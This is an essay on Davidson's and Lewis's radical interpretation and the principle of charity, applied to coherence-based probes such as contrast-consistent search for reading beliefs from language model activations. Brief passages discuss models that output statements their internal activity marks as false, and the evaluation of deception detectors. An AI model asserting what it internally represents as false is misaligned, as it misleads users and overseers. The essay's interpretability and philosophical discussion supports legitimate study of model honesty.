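# Radical interpretation, charity and the parity reply to doubts about reading machine belief

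## The objections to coherence-based probes and the reply from human belief

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means, starting with no knowledge of any of the three. The American philosopher Donald Davidson named the task in 1973, and David Lewis restated it a year later. Both were writing about interpreting people, and both thought an interpreter could make no progress without the principle of charity, the rule that one should interpret the other person as largely rational and largely right, or as wrong where the error is understandable.

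Artificial intelligence researchers now face a version of this task. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can output a false statement even when its internal activity carries the information that the statement is false. Researchers would therefore like to read a model's beliefs from that activity instead of from its text, and some methods search the activity for a signal that behaves as coherent beliefs should. Critics object that such a method presumes what it claims to find, that too many signals would pass its test, or that models are too inconsistent to believe anything. The parity reply is that people attribute beliefs to one another on the same presumption, so an objection in principle to reading machine belief would also rule out attributing beliefs to people.

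### Belief, credence and coherence

Beliefs and desires are different attitudes toward propositions. A proposition is what a sentence means, and it can be true or false. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of believing that 2+2=4 and wanting Australia to win the Ashes, a cricket series. Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain today has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain.

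Beliefs are coherent when they fit together. Outright beliefs must be logically consistent, and credences must obey the axioms of probability: no credence is below 0, a certainty gets a credence of 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible things will happen equals the sum of the credences in each. It follows that the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is therefore incoherent, whether or not it rains.

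Coherence does not require truth. A person who is certain that Paris lies in Italy, and certain that it does not lie outside Italy, is coherent but wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this independence from truth also makes coherence attractive as a test. We can check whether a set of credences treats even and odd as the only two possibilities for the number of stars in the Milky Way without knowing which is correct.

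Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, cite a version on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that carries content and plays a certain causal role. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, find that much of the work looking for beliefs inside language models relies on this second view.

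### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through a series of stages called layers, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Herrmann and Levinstein use the example prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, gradually adjusting its internal settings so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A later round of training shifts the model towards answers that people rate highly.

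Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the network's settings normally stay fixed after training. Researchers can inspect every activation, which they cannot do with the states of a living brain, but nobody can tell what the numbers stand for just by looking at them.

A probe is a small separate model that reads a network's activations and estimates, in this case, whether the network treats a statement as true. The probe never receives the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring whether someone believes a claim from nothing but a brain scan taken while the person considers it. Building a probe usually requires labels. In an example from Friedman and Duede, the probe receives the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" with the label "true", those for "Russia is smaller than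 Hungary" with the label "false", and many more such pairs. The researchers then check how well it labels sentences as true or false.

Labelling statements as true or false requires someone to know the answers, but a probe would be most useful where nobody does. A coherence-based probe avoids this problem because researchers train or select it for outputs that obey consistency rules, without using labels.

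### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known coherence-based probe, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They were concerned that the usual kinds of training do not reward truth as such. A model that learns to imitate human text may pick up common misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Their method uses neither labels nor the model's own answers. It relies on the claim that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy.

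For the question "Are cats mammals?", the method creates two texts, one that answers Yes (x⁺) and one that answers No (x⁻), and records the activations for each. The texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the difference in wording, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations over all the Yes texts from the activations for each Yes text, and do the same for the No texts. The probe then takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1. This gives p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), which stand for the probabilities that the two texts are true.

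Training adjusts the probe's weights so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to Yes and 0.2 to No. Coherent numbers would add up to 1, but these add up to 1.1. The left-hand term penalizes inconsistency between a statement and its negation by squaring the excess of 0.1, which gives 0.01. The right-hand term squares the smaller number, 0.2, which gives 0.04, so the loss for this pair is 0.05. This second term penalizes noncommittal scores, such as 0.5 for both, and Burns and colleagues also read it as a second logical rule, that every statement is either true or false.

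Neither term would do alone, as a few other pairs of outputs show.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe trained with only the consistency term could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for every input, and one trained with only the confidence term could do so by outputting 0 for every input. Using both terms rules out these solutions.

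The confidence term pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 during training, however unsure the model may be. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent but still add 0.16 to the loss, while 0.99 and 0.01 add almost nothing. The outputs are therefore not credences in any straightforward sense. At best they indicate which of two answers the network favours.

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, because the formula is symmetrical between Yes and No. A probe that gets every question right and a probe that gets every question exactly backwards do equally well by it. Burns and colleagues say so themselves. To turn a pair of outputs into one prediction they average p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁻), which for 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.85, but the loss does not settle whether a high number means "Yes" or "No". In their tests they took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They add that sentences joined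 by "and" could in principle settle the matter without labels. (If one swaps true and false throughout, "and" starts to behave like "or".)

They tried the method on six language models of the time and ten sets of questions. The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the test material. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one answer or the other, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. The more suggestive result came when they tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. This had little effect on most of the models, but one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations apparently still contained information about the right answer when its output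 became less accurate.

The question here is whether to call what these probes find a belief. Burns and colleagues used quotation marks when they wrote of searching for internal "beliefs" or "knowledge". Others have since dropped them. For example, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) presents contrast-consistent search as a way to extract latent factual beliefs.

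### Three objections

The circularity objection is that a method that assumes coherence cannot show that a model has beliefs. A search that keeps only coherent candidates will return something coherent whether or not the model believes anything, so the coherence of the result is not evidence of belief. Friedman and Duede raise a related worry that researchers project their own preconceptions onto a model and then find them there.

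The underdetermination objection is that coherence does not pick out the beliefs, because many rival candidates are equally coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of "is believed by most Westerners", a property of sentences that could pass a coherence test as well as truth does. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any way of sorting questions into two groups can achieve the best possible loss in contrast-consistent search.

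The incoherence objection is that language models are too inconsistent to have beliefs. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, found that models at the time could not represent probabilistic beliefs rationally and coherently. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, similarly argue that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT is not a thinker because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.

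### The parity reply

Laid out in steps, the reply to the circularity objection runs as follows.

1. People attribute beliefs to one another by presuming that the other person is largely rational, and coherence is part of what they presume.
2. If it were wrong in principle to look for beliefs by presuming coherence, it would be wrong with people too, and the attribution of beliefs to people would fail.
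3. The attribution of beliefs to people is in order.
4. So it is not wrong in principle to look for beliefs by presuming coherence, and an objection to coherence-based probes that rests on the presumption alone fails.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 relies on Davidson and Lewis. Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour and Lewis's from all the physical facts about a person, but both start by presuming that the person is rational.

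Premise 2 requires equal treatment of people and language models. A critic can escape this requirement by naming a difference between the two that justifies presuming coherence in people but not in models. It is not enough to say that people are made of cells and models run on chips, unless the critic also explains why being made of cells justifies the presumption.

Few people would give up premise 3, but some have come close. Chalmers recalls the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland's view that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms of folk psychology, as vague as the rest of ordinary language. Someone who expects science to replace those terms can accept everything else in the argument and conclude that neither people nor models have beliefs.

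As it stands, the argument answers only the circularity objection. To answer the others, we have to change premise 1 and the claim about people that the reply depends on. For the underdetermination objection, the claim must be that everything we could learn about a person is also consistent with rival assignments of beliefs. For the incoherence objection, it must be that people also contradict themselves but still have beliefs. One of these claims could be true and another false, so the reply may succeed against one objection and fail against another.

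It also matters whether an objection is made in principle, meaning that no amount of this kind of evidence could ever establish a belief. If the objection is only that the evidence falls short in a particular case, better evidence could answer it. People often make this distinction about one another. A juror may doubt that anyone can tell what a silent defendant believed on the night in question, without doubting that defendants have beliefs.

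Several of the most serious objections to probes are about evidence. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested contrast-consistent search and other methods on material in which some feature, such as whether a character in the prompt agreed, was more prominent to the model than truth. No method did reliably well. This is a good reason to distrust the results of such probes today, and the parity reply doesn't answer it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes another problem. Language models are easily caught asserting one thing and then its opposite, and if a model only converses and never acts, there is little evidence of which assertion should count as its real belief. When models do make decisions, researchers can compare those decisions with what the models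 assert. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared the probabilities that models reported in simplified medical diagnosis tasks with the decisions they made. The reports were imperfect summaries of the information that the decisions revealed, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. Since the force of this objection varies from one model to the next, it is hardly an objection in principle.

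The incoherence objection can be made in principle, by claiming that nothing inconsistent has beliefs, or on the evidence, by claiming that a certain model is too inconsistent. People are an obvious problem for the first claim, and only measurements of the model can settle the second. Stoljar and Zhang combine a principle about thinkers with a finding about ChatGPT, so an appeal to human irrationality can challenge the principle without challenging the finding. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) give a different reply in *How LLMs Might Think*, arguing that if language models think at all, they probably do so by association that doesn't involve rationality.

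### Where the reply appears

Writers on machine belief seldom state the parity reply in full. More often they compare machines with people in passing.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman's satirical blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (January 2026) stages a talk on how language models make medical decisions. The audience objects to the word "beliefs" because models may not have beliefs as people do. The speaker answers that it is not clear what people's beliefs are either, since the beliefs researchers elicit depend on their method, and what people report does not necessarily explain what they decide. When a listener doubts that a model's numbers behave like real probabilities, the speaker points out that the probabilities people give often break the axioms too. A reply to the incoherence objection needs these claims about people, but the speaker never draws the conclusion.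 Instead, the speaker replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representation" and eventually "pseudo-probability vectors", and the audience objects to each.

Hullman did not draw it either. In the comments under the post, she wrote that she did not mean people should casually apply "beliefs" to whatever a model professes, and that the speaker was in a difficult position, because decision theory conventionally calls what the speaker had measured a "belief distribution". She had never seen anyone object to "beliefs" for the idealized agents of theory. Another commenter was willing to give up premise 3, saying that chatbots have no beliefs but that arguably humans have none either.

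Smolin and Wilder list findings that language models change their decisions when a problem is framed differently, act against their stated beliefs and break the rules of probability. They allow that these failures call the models' rationality into question, but observe that people show all the same contradictions. They also ask how coherent a model must be for talk of its beliefs to help predict what it will do. They test whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicts the others, and find that it does so well for the most capable models.

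Herrmann and Levinstein come closest to making the full argument, although they use its parts for another purpose. They propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, one of which is coherence. They note that people do not seem to have perfectly coherent beliefs but are coherent enough for theories of belief to apply to them fruitfully, and they propose to judge language models by degree too. This supplies the argument's comparison with people. In a footnote, they report that for Davidson and Lewis coherence is a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all, and that Davidson would not count isolated "beliefs" that fail to cohere as beliefs. They use this to justify requiring coherence of a model, but it would serve equally well as premise 1 of the parity reply if Davidson and Lewis were right about people.

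## Davidson's interpreter: solving for belief and meaning together

Suppose a woman whose language nobody else speaks looks out of a window and says "Plira". If we knew that she believed it was raining and was saying so, we could work out that "Plira" means that it is raining, and if we knew what "Plira" means, we could work out what she believes. But we know neither. Perhaps "Plira" means that it is snowing, and she has mistaken the rain for snow. What she says depends on both what her words mean and what she believes, so a wrong guess about one can still fit what she says if we also guess wrong about the other. In papers from 1973 and 1974, Davidson set out an account of interpretation meant to solve for both at once.

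### Quine's field linguist

Davidson inherited the problem from his mentor, the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described what he called radical translation in 1960. In Quine's story, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* recounts, a linguist meets people whose language is wholly unknown to her. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". She reasons that in his place she would have said "Lo, a rabbit!", and tentatively takes that as the translation. She wants to write a manual that pairs their sentences with hers, and her only evidence is how they are disposed to speak when something stimulates their senses. Quine added that if a translation has people asserting startlingly false things, the translation is probably at fault. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, identifies this remark as the origin of Davidson's principle of charity.

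Davidson kept Quine's story, but instead of a translation manual he wanted a theory that connects a speaker's sentences directly with the conditions in which they are true. A manual that pairs "Plira" with the French "Il pleut" may be accurate and still be no use to someone who knows no French. Davidson also took the evidence to be the speaker's responses to things that she and the interpreter can both observe, such as the rabbit, whereas Quine had spoken of the stimulation of her senses.

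### From rain to a theory of truth

The interpreter starts by finding out which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. To hold a sentence true is to believe that it is true, and we can sometimes detect this attitude without understanding the sentence. A visitor to a church service in a foreign language can be fairly sure that the congregation holds its creed true without knowing what it means. Davidson assumed that an interpreter could recognize the attitude from a speaker's behaviour, and he called it a "vector" of meaning and belief because it results from both.

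Imagine that the interpreter spends a week with the woman at the window and makes these notes.

| Day | Circumstances | "Plira" | "Ko plira" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Raining; she is outdoors | Held true | Not held true |
| Tuesday | Dry | Not held true | Held true |
| Wednesday | Raining; she is outdoors | Held true | Not held true |
| Thursday | Dry; she is watching a lawn sprinkler | Not held true | Held true |
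| Friday | Dry; she is indoors, and a neighbour she cannot see is hosing the window | Held true | Not held true |

Until Friday she holds "Plira" true when and only when it is raining. This alone doesn't show what she believes, since she might mistake all rain for snow. The interpreter therefore applies the principle of charity and assumes that she is usually right about the weather around her. On that assumption, she believed on Monday and Wednesday that it was raining. The interpreter can then hold her beliefs fixed, solve for meaning, and propose that "Plira" is true, whenever she utters it, if and only if it is raining near her. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, points out that Davidson took this tactic from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had used it to separate what people believe from what they want.

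One sentence is not a language, however. People understand countless sentences they have never met before, so Davidson looked for a finite set of rules that would fix the conditions in which any sentence of the language is true. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to construct such a theory for artificial languages. After a few more weeks, which include some snow, the interpreter might propose four rules for the woman's language:

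1. "Plira" is true when she utters it if and only if it is raining near her.
2. "Sneva" is true when she utters it if and only if it is snowing near her.
3. "Ko" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.
4. Two sentences joined by "ut" are true if and only if both of them are true.

The interpreter may never have heard "Sneva ut ko plira", but the rules imply that it is true if and only if it is snowing near the speaker and not raining. The next time it snows there without raining, the interpreter can check whether the speaker holds the sentence true. If she does not, either one of the rules is wrong or she has made a mistake.

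The interpreter faces that choice on Friday. If "Plira" meant that water is falling outside, it wouldn't fit Thursday, when the speaker held "Ko plira" true while water was falling from the sprinkler. If it meant that it is raining or that water is running down a window, it would fit all five days. But suppose that on Friday she opens the door, sees the neighbour with the hose and switches to "Ko plira" while the water is still running down the glass. That revised meaning cannot explain the switch, but the switch makes sense if she thought it was raining and then found out that it wasn't. Anyone sitting where she sat might have made the same mistake, so the interpreter keeps the rule for "Plira" and treats Friday as an error.

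Until Thursday, the woman and the interpreter agreed about the weather, so he could have described the week up to then in terms of what she said and when it rained, with little need to mention her beliefs. Ellis quotes Davidson's remark that "Error is what gives belief its point", meaning that we need the idea of belief to explain the gap between what is true and what someone holds true.

The procedure does not rule out every bad theory. If we add "and 2 + 2 = 4" to the rule for "Plira", the new rule will match the weather just as well as the old one, although she was surely not talking about arithmetic. Critics raised objections like this in 1976. Davidson required the whole theory to fit the evidence, and its rules to be laws covering what she would have said as well as what she did say. But as Ludwig explains, the rule with the arithmetic added could be just as lawlike. He recommends explicitly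 telling the interpreter to look for rules that translate the speaker's words, and then asking whether the evidence is enough to find them.

### Two kinds of charity

The interpreter made two charitable assumptions during that week. He took "ko" to mean "not" because each day the woman held exactly one of "Plira" and "Ko plira" true, as a consistent person with an opinion about the weather would. This assumes that she reasons largely in accordance with logic, an assumption Davidson later called the principle of coherence. The interpreter also assumed that she is usually right about the weather. That assumption falls under what Davidson called the principle of correspondence, by which the interpreter attributes to her the beliefs he would have in her position.

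Coherence cannot replace correspondence. If we cover up the column of circumstances, the two columns on the right are coherent, but they would be just as coherent if "Plira" meant that it is dry. Contrast-consistent search has the same problem with "Yes" and "No". In the woman's case, we can tell from the weather which meaning is right. In a 1980 essay collected in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) wrote that logical consistency secures the interpretation only of logical words such as "not" and "and". For everything else, the interpreter has to assume further agreement.

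Maximizing that agreement above all else would be a mistake. On Friday the interpreter disagreed with the woman about the weather and understood her better as a result. Davidson admitted that he could give only rough guidance about where agreement matters most. Agreement about laws and regularities usually matters more than agreement about particular cases, and agreement about what anyone can observe matters more than agreement about what is hidden or inferred. The woman could not see the neighbour's hose, so an error about it does little to weaken the theory. If she had held "Plira" true while standing in bright sunshine, the interpreter would have had much more reason to doubt the rule.

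Davidson thought that no one could interpret a speaker without charity. Part of his reason is practical, since an interpreter cannot solve for meaning without holding belief steady. But he also thought that a belief's relations to other beliefs make it the belief it is. To interpret someone as believing that it is raining, we must credit her with many other beliefs, perhaps that rain is wet and that it falls from the sky. If she seemed to deny all of these, we would have less and less reason to say that her belief was about rain at all. Even disagreement therefore needs a background of agreement. As Eelink (2014) explains in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*, any one of a person's beliefs may be false on this view, but they cannot all be false at once.

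Davidson compared the presumption of rationality to an assumption we make when we measure length. We assume that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If this failed even once, we could no longer assign lengths as we do. Similarly, he thought, we can assign contents to someone's thoughts only if we find those thoughts more or less coherent. He conceded that the cases differ because people do not agree on the standards of rationality outside logic and decision theory, and we cannot compare our standards with someone else's without relying on our own.

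Ellis questions the argument's starting point. Even if an interpreter must presume rationality to succeed, the conclusion that believers are rational follows only if believers are the sort of thing an interpreter can succeed in interpreting. According to Ellis, Davidson assumes this from the outset and gives little independent argument for it. Someone who thinks beliefs are private inner states could accept the whole procedure as good advice for interpreters and still deny that it reveals what beliefs are.

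Davidson supports premise 1 of the parity reply, that people attribute beliefs to one another by presuming rationality, only as a claim about the standard that such attributions must meet. How people actually arrive at them is a matter for psychology. In 1973 he wrote that all understanding of another person's speech involves radical interpretation, even between speakers of the same language. But by 1980 he was saying that his account was not meant to throw any direct light on how people come to understand each other in real life. He offered it to show how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another.

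### Starting from preferences

Holding a sentence true is all or nothing, so it does not capture credences. This matters for interpretation because the meaning of a sentence such as "He has measles" depends partly on what the speaker counts as evidence for it. An interpreter can discover what the speaker counts as evidence by noticing how the speaker's credence in one sentence rises or falls with her credence in another, but not by recording only which sentences she holds true. We also cannot tell that someone holds a sentence true, Davidson thought, without assuming a lot about what she wants. A person who says that the soup is delicious may only want to please the cook.

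In 1980, and again in lectures he published in 1990, Davidson proposed a unified theory that recovers credences, desires and meanings together. He had the background for it, since much of his early work was in decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* notes. Ramsey had already shown how to recover credences and desires from choices. What people choose depends on both how much they want each outcome and how likely they think it is, so we can't infer either from a choice alone. Ramsey started by finding something that a person considers exactly as likely as not. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee but does not mind whether she gets tea on heads and coffee on tails or the other way round. If she does not care about the coin for its own sake, she must think heads and tails equally likely. We can then use bets on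 the coin to measure how much she values other things, and use those values to work out her other credences.

Ramsey's method requires an interpreter to offer bets, which requires a shared language. Davidson needed evidence he could collect before sharing a language. He chose the attitude of preferring that one sentence be true rather than another, which we might recognize in someone without knowing what either sentence means. He then borrowed the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which avoids bets by giving each proposition both a credence and a desirability. A proposition's desirability is, roughly, how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. Davidson applied Jeffrey's rules to sentences that nobody had yet interpreted.

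The central rule concerns two sentences, s and t, that the person is certain are not both true, though she gives some credence to at least one of them. Writing P for credence and des for desirability:

des(s or t) = (P(s) × des(s) + P(t) × des(t)) / (P(s) + P(t))

The desirability of "s or t" is the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each sentence is. For example, a gardener wants light rain tomorrow but fears heavy rain. She gives light rain a credence of 1/4 and a desirability of 4, and heavy rain a credence of 1/12 and a desirability of −4. The numerator is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3, and the denominator is 1/3, so the desirability of rain of either kind is 2. This is positive because she thinks light rain is three times as likely as heavy rain.

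The rule becomes a way of finding credences when t is the negation of s. "It will rain or it will not" is a tautology, a sentence that logic alone makes true. Nobody is pleased or sorry to learn it, so Jeffrey set its desirability at 0. The credences in a sentence A and its negation add up to 1, and the averaging rule then gives

0 = P(A) × des(A) + (1 − P(A)) × des(not-A)

Solving for the credence gives

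P(A) = des(not-A) / (des(not-A) − des(A))

Let A be "It will rain tomorrow", with the desirability of 2 just worked out, and suppose that the desirability of no rain is −1. Then P(A) = −1 / (−1 − 2) = 1/3. This is the sum of the earlier 1/4 and 1/12, but the interpreter has now recovered it from desirabilities alone. Rain would be very good news and its absence only mildly bad news, so she cannot have been expecting rain with much confidence. If the desirability of no rain had been −6, her credence in rain would have been 3/4.

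The interpreter cannot observe numbers such as 2 or 1/3 in a gardener's behaviour. The interpreter starts with only her rankings of sentences, but these already carry information about her credences. Suppose she ranks two sentences equally, and above a tautology, but would be sorrier to learn that the second is false than that the first is. By the formula, she must have a higher credence in the second. With enough such comparisons, and some technical assumptions about how many sentences there are to compare, Jeffrey could construct numerical scales for both desirability and credence, although other credences may fit the same preferences.

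To use the formula, though, the interpreter must already know which sentence is the negation of which, and which sentences are tautologies. Davidson showed that the interpreter can work this out from preferences too, by looking for a connective that means "not both", as in "not both s and t". This connective can be used to define all the other truth-functional connectives. For example, "not both s and s" amounts to "not s".

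Suppose the woman at the window has a word "zu" that joins two sentences, and the interpreter wonders whether it means "not both". If it does, then "s zu s" is the negation of s, for any sentence s. The interpreter can also build a tautology without understanding anything in it, by taking any sentence r formed with "zu" and constructing "r zu (r zu r)", which would mean "not both r and not-r". By the averaging rule, a sentence and its negation can't both rank above a tautology or both rank below it, because the tautology's value is an average of theirs. So if "zu" means "not both", she should never rank s and "s zu s" both above the supposed tautology or both below it.

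Other meanings fail this test. If "zu" meant "and", then "s zu s" would be equivalent to s, and the test would fail as soon as she ranked anything above the supposed tautology. A connective that always produced a tautology would pass, but then she would rank all sentences of the form "s zu s" equally, which the interpreter can also check. Davidson concluded that if the test holds for all her sentences and she does not rank all sentences of the form "s zu s" equally, "zu" can only mean "not both", provided that the truth of a compound formed with "zu" depends only on the truth of its parts. If she also ranks "ko s" equally with "s zu s" for every sentence s, "ko" means "not". The interpreter has now identified two logical words without using the weather.

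At this point he can in theory work out how confident she is of every sentence in her language, but he does not yet understand a single complete sentence. Patterns among the sentences she accepts and rejects can reveal more of their logical structure, including words for "all", "some" and "is identical to". To go further, he has to look at her surroundings. If her credence in "Plira" regularly rises when it starts to rain and falls when it stops, he can propose the same rule as before. For sentences further from observation, he relies on what she treats as evidence for them. The later theory therefore depends on correspondence as much as the earlier one did.

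It also assumes a great deal. The woman's preferences must follow Jeffrey's rules closely enough for the calculations to work, and the interpreter must be able to tell which of two sentences she would rather have true. The second assumption did not worry Davidson much. He argued that an interpreter who picked the wrong behaviour as a sign of preference would get unintelligible results and know to try something else.

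### An interpreter who sees only behaviour

In both versions, the interpreter works from what the speaker says and does and what is going on around her, without looking inside her head. Ludwig describes this evidence as ultimately purely behavioural. Davidson did not regard this as a handicap, because he thought that an interpreter who knew everything a speaker would do, and in what circumstances, could know everything she believes.

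A researcher with a coherence-based probe works from activations, which are more like the woman's brain states than like anything she says or does. Davidson wrote about computers in two 1990 essays, which Marcia Cavell summarizes in her introduction to *Problems of Rationality*. He held that knowing a computer's program is like knowing an organism's neurophysiology, and that neither by itself entitles us to attribute thoughts. We could say that information is "represented in the system", but we could not interpret the system as having it. He also objected that in Alan Turing's test, where an interpreter judges whether a machine thinks by its answers to questions, the interpreter sees too little of the machine's surroundings to tell what, if anything, its words are about. Anyone who rests premise 1 on Davidson may therefore presume coherence when interpreting what a speaker says and does in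 a shared world, but must still argue for presuming it when searching a network's activations.

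## Lewis's interpreter: from physical facts to a person's beliefs

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows much more than Davidson's. She starts with every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and the mass and charge of every particle in his body. She also knows his physical history and which events in him depend on which others. She isn't told what he believes, wants or means, and has to work out all three.

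Lewis asked for Karl's beliefs and desires in both our language and Karl's. Suppose Karl speaks the same language as the woman at the window. Then "Karl believes that it is raining" describes him in our language, and "Karl believes what 'Plira' expresses" describes him in his own. The meaning of "Plira" connects the two descriptions. A full solution would also include Karl's credence in rain and how strongly he wants to stay dry.

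Lewis did not suppose that anybody could collect all this data. He used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatize the question of how the physical facts about Karl make it true that Karl believes one thing and not another. The practical impossibility of her task is therefore no objection, because Lewis was not asking how we could find out what Karl believes.

The question presupposes that the physical facts settle what Karl believes, to the extent that anything does. Two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs. Lewis called this a minimal sort of materialism. If Karl turned out to have an astral body, the physics of astral bodies would be added to the data. This view allows for vagueness, because where the physical facts don't settle what Karl believes, there is no further fact to discover.

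Belief is not a concept in physics, so the interpreter needs principles that connect physical facts to beliefs. Lewis proposed six, taken from common sense about how people's beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another and to what people perceive and do.

### Charity and Rationalization

Under Lewis's principle of charity, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire, judged by our standards. Lewis answered the complaint that this is only our opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

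Lewis thought it more charitable to make allowances for Karl's life than to crudely give him the interpreter's own beliefs. We should not ascribe one of our beliefs to Karl if nothing in his evidence or training gave him a reason to share it, and we should ascribe a mistake to him if we would have made it in his place. For example, if his parents, teachers and books all told him that whales are fish, we should conclude that he believes it.

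We can treat an inductive method as a rule that takes a lifetime of evidence and yields a system of beliefs. There must be a single method that yields roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. Similarly, there must be a single set of basic values that yields roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his. The fit need only be rough, because training can change how people reason and what they value, as well as what they know. In Lewis's examples, Karl may or may not have learned to beware of hasty generalizations, or to like raw eel.

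Under the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make that a good thing from his point of view. Lewis stated this in terms of expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Of all the alternative ways Karl could behave at a given moment, the one that happens should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it, according to those beliefs and desires. "Behaviour" here means bodily movement. The data include the path Karl's fingers take, but not the fact that he is signing a cheque, since that depends partly on what he intends.

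We cannot compare the expected utilities of Karl's options if his beliefs and desires are a complete muddle, so Lewis required them to be coherent enough for the comparison, though not perfectly coherent.

### What an umbrella shows

Suppose Karl picks up an umbrella on his way out. Carrying it costs him 1 unit of utility whatever the weather, and getting wet would cost him 5. He will get wet if it rains and he has no umbrella, and not otherwise. If p is his credence in rain, the expected cost of taking the umbrella is 1 and the expected cost of leaving it is 5p. Taking it is therefore better when

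5p > 1, or p > 0.2

So his credence in rain is at least 0.2, since at exactly 0.2 the options tie and the principle allows either. This tells us very little about whether he expects rain, because he would have taken the umbrella whether his credence was 0.25 or he was certain of rain.

Even that lower bound depends on what he wants. If getting wet is 50 times as bad for him as carrying the umbrella, taking it is better when 50p > 1, and the bound falls to 0.02. A man who dreads rain and thinks there is a one in thirty chance of it will take the umbrella, and so will a man who mildly dislikes rain and is sure it is coming. And if Karl enjoys carrying an umbrella, his taking it needn't tell us anything about his credence in rain. We cannot distinguish these possibilities by applying Rationalization to a single action.

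Charity lets the interpreter use Karl's evidence as well. The table shows three mornings on which he takes the umbrella. We assume that getting wet would lower his utility by 5, and that anyone who trusts a forecast adopts its probability as their credence.

| Karl's evidence | His credence in rain, by Charity | Expected cost of leaving the umbrella | Does taking it make sense, at a cost of 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
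| Dark clouds and a forecast of a 60% chance of rain | 0.6 | 3 | Yes |
| Closed curtains, and last week's newspaper with a forecast of 60% | 0.6 | 3 | Yes |
| A clear sky and a forecast of 5% | 0.05 | 0.25 | No |

On the cloudy morning, the interpreter can replace "above 0.2" with "about 0.6". She gets the same answer on the morning with the old newspaper, even if the sky behind the curtains is clear, because anyone who took the paper for today's would have made the same mistake.

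The clear morning is harder to explain. With a credence of 0.05 in rain, Karl has good reason to take the umbrella only if getting wet would be more than 20 times as bad for him as carrying it, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. The interpreter can search his history for a reason. If he is carrying the only copy of a manuscript, it is quite believable that getting wet would be that bad. If she finds nothing, she could still make sense of his action by attributing to him an extraordinary dread of rain, or a credence of 0.6 under a cloudless sky, but both would be uncharitable. No solution then satisfies both principles perfectly, and she must look for the best compromise.

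### Four principles about language

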